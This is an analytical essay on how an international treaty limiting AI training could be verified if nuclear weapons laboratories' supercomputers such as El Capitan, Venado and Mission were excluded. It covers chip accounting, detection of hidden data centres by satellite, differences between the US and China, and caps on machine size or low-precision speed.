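Take an imaginary state that has received 10 million H100-equivalents, according to factory and sales records. It declares 9.85 million at sites open to inspection and says that it has another 60,000 at excluded sites:

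10,000,000 − 9,850,000 − 60,000 = 90,000

Other states would then ask about the 90,000 chips, which have about twice the capacity of El Capitan. The declaring state might show that some are in warehouses and that others broke and went to a recycler. Any chips it could not account for might be in a hidden data centre.

Suppose the state keeps secret how many H100-equivalents are at its excluded sites. Other states know that 150,000 are undeclared, but they have to guess how many of those are at excluded sites. If they estimate between 20,000 and 150,000, the unexplained remainder could be anything from zero to 130,000. The state could avoid accounting for any missing chip by saying that it was at an excluded site.

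Real production records would contain errors too. The table adds an error of 1% in the number of chips the state received.

| Production records | Excluded number | Possible unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|
| exact | stated as 60,000 | 90,000 |
| exact | secret, thought to be 20,000 to 150,000 | 0 to 130,000 |
| within 1% | stated as 60,000 | 0 to 190,000 |
| within 1% | secret, thought to be 20,000 to 150,000 | 0 to 230,000 |

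An exclusion of unknown size does the most harm to an agreement whose other records are good. If those records are exact, keeping the exclusion's size secret turns a single number into a wide range. If they have an error of only 1%, the range is already wide without the secrecy, which raises its upper end by 40,000.

The stated number could be false. The state might declare 60,000 H100-equivalents at its laboratories when they hold only 20,000, and put the other 40,000 in a secret building. This would make little difference to a limit on training, because nobody can inspect those chips in either place. If the other figures are right, the rest of the world still knows how much computing power it can't inspect.

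Public records today are much less accurate than in this example. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it identified the facilities housing only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. (These "chips" seem to be H100-equivalents, the unit in which Epoch AI reports ownership.) An inspector who knows that Microsoft owns a chip still doesn't know which building to visit. But Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government could probably find many more.

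Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is about 22 times El Capitan's capacity, so nobody using public figures alone would notice if the United States left El Capitan out of its declaration.

Much of this uncertainty has innocent causes, so even a state with nothing to hide would have some chips left unaccounted for. Epoch AI estimates who owns NVIDIA's chips from the company's reported revenue, analysts' estimates of its customers' shares and the customers' own spending. It has no full breakdown of owners for about a quarter of the chips' computing power. The ownership figures also leave out the $21 billion of inventory that NVIDIA held at the end of 2025. And because NVIDIA often delivers to companies that assemble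 servers, a chip can count as a customer's before it reaches that customer.

A treaty could provide better information for the accounting by placing inspectors at chip manufacturers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. The inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory, but they would still have to work out where existing chips had gone.

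### What satellites can and cannot add

Satellites can help find a hidden data centre from its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. It usually needs a row of large cooling towers or chillers, which looks odd on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American data showing that only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

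The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one program, by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that size, but only four sites were that small. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

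Their limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records might reveal an unusual customer, but a state could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. If the computers were underground, sensors could detect vibrations from the cooling equipment, but only from nearby, and the operator could dampen them.

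Finding every site above 10 megawatts would not be enough for the strictest training limit. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites would probably miss, could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month if it used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed.

El Capitan's location is public, but its cooling plant looks the same from above whether the machine is simulating a warhead or training a language model. Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data centre to determining its use "a large leap". Satellite images could show that an excluded site was growing, because a new hall would need cooling towers and a larger electricity supply, but they would not show that technicians had replaced the chips in an existing hall.

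A laboratory that replaced H100s with newer B200s could increase its AI capacity by nearly 80% without using more electricity. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,470 watts. A B200 and its share draw about 2,080 watts, but a B200 does the work of roughly 2.5 H100s.

An exclusion could also weaken satellite evidence. Suppose American analysts found an unregistered 20-megawatt data centre on a Chinese military base. The building would be good evidence of a violation if the agreement required every large computer to be registered, but if states could keep excluded sites completely secret, China could say that this was one of them. A confidential list of excluded locations would prevent that excuse, because a data centre missing from both the register and the list would still be a violation. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues forbids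 deliberate concealment from other parties' satellites, and the states could extend that rule to excluded sites. Neither measure would require the host to let anyone inside.

### Why the same clause would affect the two countries differently

Outsiders can count American laboratory machines fairly easily, because the government announces most of the large ones and they use chips from AMD and NVIDIA, which rely on factories abroad. If the United States left a new machine out of its declaration, sales or factory records might reveal the missing chips. These records are less useful for the classified cloud that Amazon provides to the weapons programme, because Amazon buys so many chips for other customers.

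China's largest known state machines use Chinese processors, and most are missing from the TOP500. Epoch AI's ownership data, the best public count of chips, cover only those made by NVIDIA, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. The 20.2 million total therefore omits the processors in OceanLight, and probably those in LineShine and CNIS. If China excluded all three machines, subtracting its declared chips from that total would not reveal them.

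Foreign factory records are also becoming less useful for counting the rest of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the country's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Anyone counting these chips would increasingly depend on what Chinese manufacturers chose to disclose.

Smuggling adds far more uncertainty than any known laboratory machine. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a range about 29 times El Capitan's capacity. Accountants can find unreported equipment by comparing countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch suggests that about $3 billion of equipment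 went unreported on one side, but it does not identify the buyers.

It is even harder to say how much of China's computing power belongs to the state. Epoch AI's category for China combines government owners with private companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* guesses that government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems together use about 45,000 H100-equivalents, but calls this one of the hardest parts to estimate. Its total for China is also far below Epoch AI's, so the guess is a weak basis for deciding how large an exclusion should be.

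China has a different reason to worry about the United States, which could do classified work in commercial data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners of AI chips held about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the Pentagon rented 1% of that for classified work, it would have more than twice the capacity of the weapons laboratories' known machines. China could see the data centres in satellite images but couldn't tell which customers were using them.

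### Who would gain?

Neither government has had to negotiate over such a clause, so their positions can only be inferred. American negotiators could object that China can already count the American machines that would be excluded, while the United States cannot count the Chinese ones. They would also expect this imbalance to grow as China made more of its own chips. On the other hand, the exclusion would keep American warhead data away from foreign inspectors, and El Capitan alone has more AI capacity than OceanLight, LineShine and CNIS combined.

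Chinese negotiators could reply that the number of announced machines is irrelevant. The United States has much more computing power to move into an excluded category, and its companies could also supply the finished AI models. American officials can also ask NVIDIA and AMD for sales records, while China has no similar access to the companies that supply the Pentagon. But China could hide the size of its weapons academy's computers and the names of their manufacturers.

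If both countries excluded classified machines, China would probably gain more secrecy and the United States would probably gain more usable computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the two countries would check each other's enforcement, so their detection estimates cannot show which advantage matters more.

A requirement to state the number of excluded chips would also reveal more new information about China than about the United States, which has already published most of these numbers for its best-known laboratory machines. In return, China might ask the United States to disclose the size of its classified cloud.

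## Could laboratory compute be capped or separated?

An agreement could let a weapons laboratory keep its work secret and limit only the size or kind of its machines. A strict ceiling on training would require a very low size limit. Keeping a machine from reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a year would mean limiting it to about 80 H100-equivalents, and El Capitan has 44,600. A ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would allow about 8,000, which is enough for Venado but not for El Capitan. Limits on the kind of hardware would interfere less with simulation work, but manufacturers now put simulation and AI circuits in the same chips.

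### How small a cap would have to be

Other states could not see how a secret machine spent its time, so a cap has to be set as if the machine did only AI training for a full year. One H100-equivalent at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year, by the formula used earlier for training times. Dividing a training limit by that number gives the size, in H100-equivalents, of the largest machine that could not exceed the limit in a year.

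| Training limit (FLOP) | Largest machine allowed (H100-equivalents) | El Capitan (44,600) | Venado (2,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 | 560 times too large | 32 times too large |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 800 | 56 times too large | 3 times too large |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 8,000 | 5.6 times too large | allowed |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 80,000 | allowed | allowed |

A cap of 80 H100-equivalents would leave El Capitan with 81 of its 45,000 chips, about a sixth of one cabinet. Even Starlight, the small first part of Mission, would exceed the cap. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes it as two racks, each with 72 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs a Japanese national computing centre, puts a Rubin's 16-bit speed at 4 petaflop/s. At that speed,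 Starlight has about 580 H100-equivalents and could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 50 days.

The strictest cap on size would effectively ban the laboratories' large machines, while the loosest would allow all their known machines combined.

States would also have to agree on how to measure capacity. Scher and colleagues count a training run's operations either as performed or in 16-bit equivalents, whichever is higher. A Rubin chip is more than four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. A cap of 80 H100-equivalents, measured at 16 bits, would allow 20 Rubins, which could perform 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year of 8-bit training. The cap would also have to be lower if a run could last longer than a year.

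### A national quota or a limit per site

A national quota would cap the total capacity a state could keep at excluded sites. Earlier treaties have set limits below what states already owned. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and START I, under which Washington and Moscow each phased out more than 4,000 warheads.

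Other states would check a quota mainly through chip accounting. A quota would keep a government from moving ever more machines into the exclusion, but would not prevent a forbidden training run. A state with a quota of 60,000 H100-equivalents could put them all in one building and complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 hours, or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in seven weeks.

A quota slightly above present capacity would barely constrain the laboratories at first. Later they would have to compete for it with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and each new generation of chips would use more of it. If Los Alamos replaced every GPU in Venado with a Rubin, the machine would take up about four times as much of the quota, measured by 16-bit speed. The laboratory says a Rubin has over 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's GPUs, presumably at a lower precision.

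A limit per site is easier to check, because inspectors need to count chips in only one place. But several sites can train one model together. Three weapons laboratories with 8,000 H100-equivalents each could together reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four months. The agreement would also need a national limit, or limits on the connections between sites.

A limit of 8,000 per site would require Livermore to divide El Capitan among six sites. Its largest simulations need all their processors on one very fast network, whereas AI training can run on processors some distance apart. The limit could therefore hinder warhead simulation more than the AI training it was meant to prevent.

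### Limiting low-precision speed

Article VII of the draft treaty would let the Technical Body block El Capitan's fast low-precision circuits and leave 64-bit arithmetic alone. The machine's ordinary 64-bit speed is equivalent to about 2,800 H100s. That is well below the cap of 8,000, so Livermore could meet that cap without removing any chips, but it is 35 times the cap of 80.

Checking that the AI circuits stay blocked is difficult, because they would still be in the chips. Sealed processors might keep them blocked, but these have only been proposed. Checking would be simpler if the laboratory bought chips made without fast AI circuits, since inspectors would then only need to identify the model. Sandia is testing an unusual design in a prototype called Spectra, whose chips analyse a program as it runs and prioritise its tasks, according to the Albuquerque Journal. But Spectra is far from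 being a replacement for El Capitan, and its new architecture is not necessarily slow at AI.

The laboratory would also have to run its permitted AI models somewhere else.

The same article of the draft permits limits on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Such limits would directly slow simulations. Los Alamos lists scattered memory access among the worst bottlenecks in its weapons codes.

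### Separating AI machines from simulation machines

Livermore could not separate El Capitan's AI hardware by moving some of the equipment, because each chip combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package. Even if a technician could remove the GPUs, the simulations would lose most of their speed, because the GPUs also do most of the 64-bit arithmetic.

Venado would be somewhat easier to divide, since its 920 CPU-only chips could form a small simulation machine. At Sandia, teams share hardware by choice. Sandia Lab News (2026) reports that the developers of Atlas, the laboratory's own generative AI tool, were among the first users of Cronus, a new GPU cluster, and that simulation teams are starting to use the same nodes.

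Mission comes closer to a separated design. Los Alamos has divided it into three parts, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes:

| Part | Processors | Main work | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | CPUs only | the most complex 3D simulations | September 2027 |
| Sandstone | CPUs and Rubin GPUs | AI training and medium-sized 3D simulations | September 2027 |
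| Starlight | CPUs and Rubin GPUs | running large AI models, and some simulations | November 2026 |

A treaty could exclude Ranger and cap the other two. Ranger seems to account for the 2,300 standalone CPUs that NVIDIA says Mission will have. LineShine shows that CPUs can also train AI, so excluding Ranger would carry some risk. But even if each of Ranger's CPUs matched LineShine's in 16-bit arithmetic, a generous assumption, Ranger would have only about 560 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would check that Ranger contained no GPUs and trace its cables.

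Sandstone would be harder to cap. Los Alamos wants to use it to train models with more than 500 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training one from scratch would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 30 times the draft's ceiling. The laboratory might only adapt existing models, but the draft limits such work to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, enough to train a model of that size on only about 33 billion tokens of new text. Sandstone will also run simulations, so a cap on its GPUs would limit those as well as AI training.

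All three parts will share storage, and the laboratory's main argument for Mission is that scientists can combine simulation, AI and data analysis on one system. Full separation would remove that advantage and might also require a second set of buildings, staff and software.

### Classified Mission, open Vision

The United States could instead divide AI work between classified and unclassified machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says that Mission will do only classified work, while Vision will support unclassified research and have similar AI capabilities. An agreement could require all large training runs to happen on Vision, where inspectors could examine them, and limit Mission to running the finished models. This partly matches the existing plan, since NVIDIA expects scientists to train models and test ideas on Vision before moving to higher-stakes work.

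If AI training were restricted to open machines, Los Alamos could not train a model on Restricted Data, because that data cannot go onto an open machine. Inspectors would also need evidence that nobody was using Sandstone for training on the classified side, so the problem of checking a secret machine would remain.

A machine can also move from unclassified to classified work during its life. Roadrunner, a Los Alamos supercomputer of 2008, did unclassified science before the laboratory moved it to classified stockpile work, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *100 Supercomputers Later, Los Alamos High-Performance Computing Still Supports National Security Mission*. Venado made the same move in 2025. A treaty could count a machine against the national quota from the day it moved.

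The last parts of Mission should arrive in September 2027, and the machine should begin classified production in March 2028. Between those dates, foreign inspectors could count chips, examine the links and install meters before any warhead data was on the system. American security staff would then have to search the hall for hidden devices, and every later upgrade would make the count less useful.

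### Does certification need ever more computing?

The laboratories would probably object that they cannot certify untested warheads on machines that never get faster. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Mission Platform*, modernising the stockpile "necessitates continuous improvements in our computational capabilities". The laboratory expects its Mission supercomputer to cut its largest simulations from months to days and to run several at once. In its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy lists seven warhead modernisation programmes under way and requests $27.4 billion for weapons activities, 35% more than the year before.

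These statements come from organisations seeking money from Congress, and they concern more than keeping old warheads reliable. Mission's planned uses include studies of ageing, new materials, new manufacturing methods and possibly different delivery vehicles. The laboratories already assess the present stockpile with their existing machines, so a cap at today's level would slow new designs before it endangered the yearly assessment. Other nuclear powers might welcome the slowdown.

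The need to replace old machines gives the laboratories a better argument. Crossroads, the Los Alamos machine that Mission will replace, reaches the end of its useful life in 2027. A laboratory buying new hardware must choose from what is on the market, and most manufacturers design for AI.

Supporters of a cap could reply that weapons codes need 64-bit speed far more than AI speed, so a limit on AI would do them little harm. Ranger, the partition without GPUs that Los Alamos is buying for its most complex simulations, is good evidence for this. Los Alamos expects it to run the three laboratories' codes more than three times as fast as Crossroads, computer for computer. Those codes mainly need quick access to memory. The reply is weaker for Livermore, which runs its simulations on El Capitan's GPUs, and for the medium-sized simulations planned for Sandstone.

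### What chip makers now sell

For simulations that do need GPUs, the chips that provide 64-bit speed increasingly provide a lot of AI speed too. The table lists peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second, from Matsuoka and from *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026), and adds El Capitan's chip for comparison.

| GPU | 64-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Ratio | Chips needed to match El Capitan's 64-bit peak |
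|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 61 | 1,960 | 32 | 45,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 79 | 5,000 | 64 | 35,000 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 110 | 69,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 | 84,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 3,800 | 2.1 million |

If Livermore replaced El Capitan with enough Rubins to keep the same 64-bit speed, the new machine would have about 340,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times as many as El Capitan has. A fixed cap on AI capacity would rule out the new machine even if Livermore had no interest in AI.

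The trend also affects codes that are now limited mainly by memory speed. Rubin has much faster memory than older GPUs but slower 64-bit arithmetic, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck more often. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of scientific programs on a current AMD GPU and projected that about 50 would go from memory-limited to arithmetic-limited on a Rubin. About 100 would on AMD's AI chip, the MI455X. All the researchers work for AMD, which plans to sell a GPU with strong 64-bit hardware, the MI430X, in 2027. The MI430X might suit a weapons laboratory, but it will also support AI.

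### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic on AI circuits

NVIDIA has responded to the loss of 64-bit hardware with emulation, in which AI circuits do 64-bit work in many small steps. One version of the leading method, the Ozaki scheme, replaces large numbers with their remainders after division by several smaller ones. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, a computer could multiply their remainders after division by 20, then do the same for 21. Those products leave remainders of 11 and 13 when divided by 20 and 21 respectively, and the only number below 420 that has both remainders is 391, the correct answer. The real method uses about 12 to 16 divisors and works on whole tables of numbers, called matrices.

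Emulating 64-bit arithmetic undermines a limit on low-precision speed, because physics calculations would then use the same 8-bit circuits as AI training. Matsuoka's figures for Rubin imply that each emulated 64-bit operation takes about 37 operations at 8 bits. To match El Capitan's 64-bit peak through emulation, a laboratory would need roughly 100 exaflop/s of 8-bit speed. A machine allowed that speed could complete a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in less than seven hours.

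How much this matters depends on how many simulations can use emulation, and specialists disagree. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Ten of the eleven programs they studied, which included models of fluids and particle transport, do not spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. On an NVIDIA B200, emulation was 3.5 times as fast as the native hardware for very large matrices but less than a third as fast for small ones, and it could triple memory use.

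Matsuoka argues that programmers could rewrite far more of scientific computing for 8-bit circuits without losing accuracy. His argument relies on a mathematical model, and he has not yet published the full measurements. He accepts that some programs that do little arithmetic on each number they fetch still run better on 64-bit hardware. Los Alamos describes its hardest codes similarly, as limited by memory access and full of branching decisions. A precision limit would probably do little harm to those codes today. It could do more harm in a few years, because the Genesis Mission, according to Matsuoka, has named emulation as its fallback for accurate science on AI chips.

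### How better algorithms shrink a cap

Algorithmic progress would also weaken a fixed cap. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the cap would have to fall at the same rate to keep its original effect.

| Years after signing | Cap that began at 8,000 H100-equivalents | Cap that began at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 27 |
| 2 | 890 | 9 |
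| 3 | 300 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 |

Venado starts well under the larger cap but would exceed it early in the second year. After four years, the smaller cap would allow a single H100.

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. A cap that falls on a fixed schedule would lag behind a discovery like that. The draft lets the Technical Body's director tighten the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to extend it.

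The states could write a falling cap into the agreement from the start, but the laboratories' compute needs are rising. By the fourth year, a cap that began at 8,000 would be too small for Starlight's two racks.
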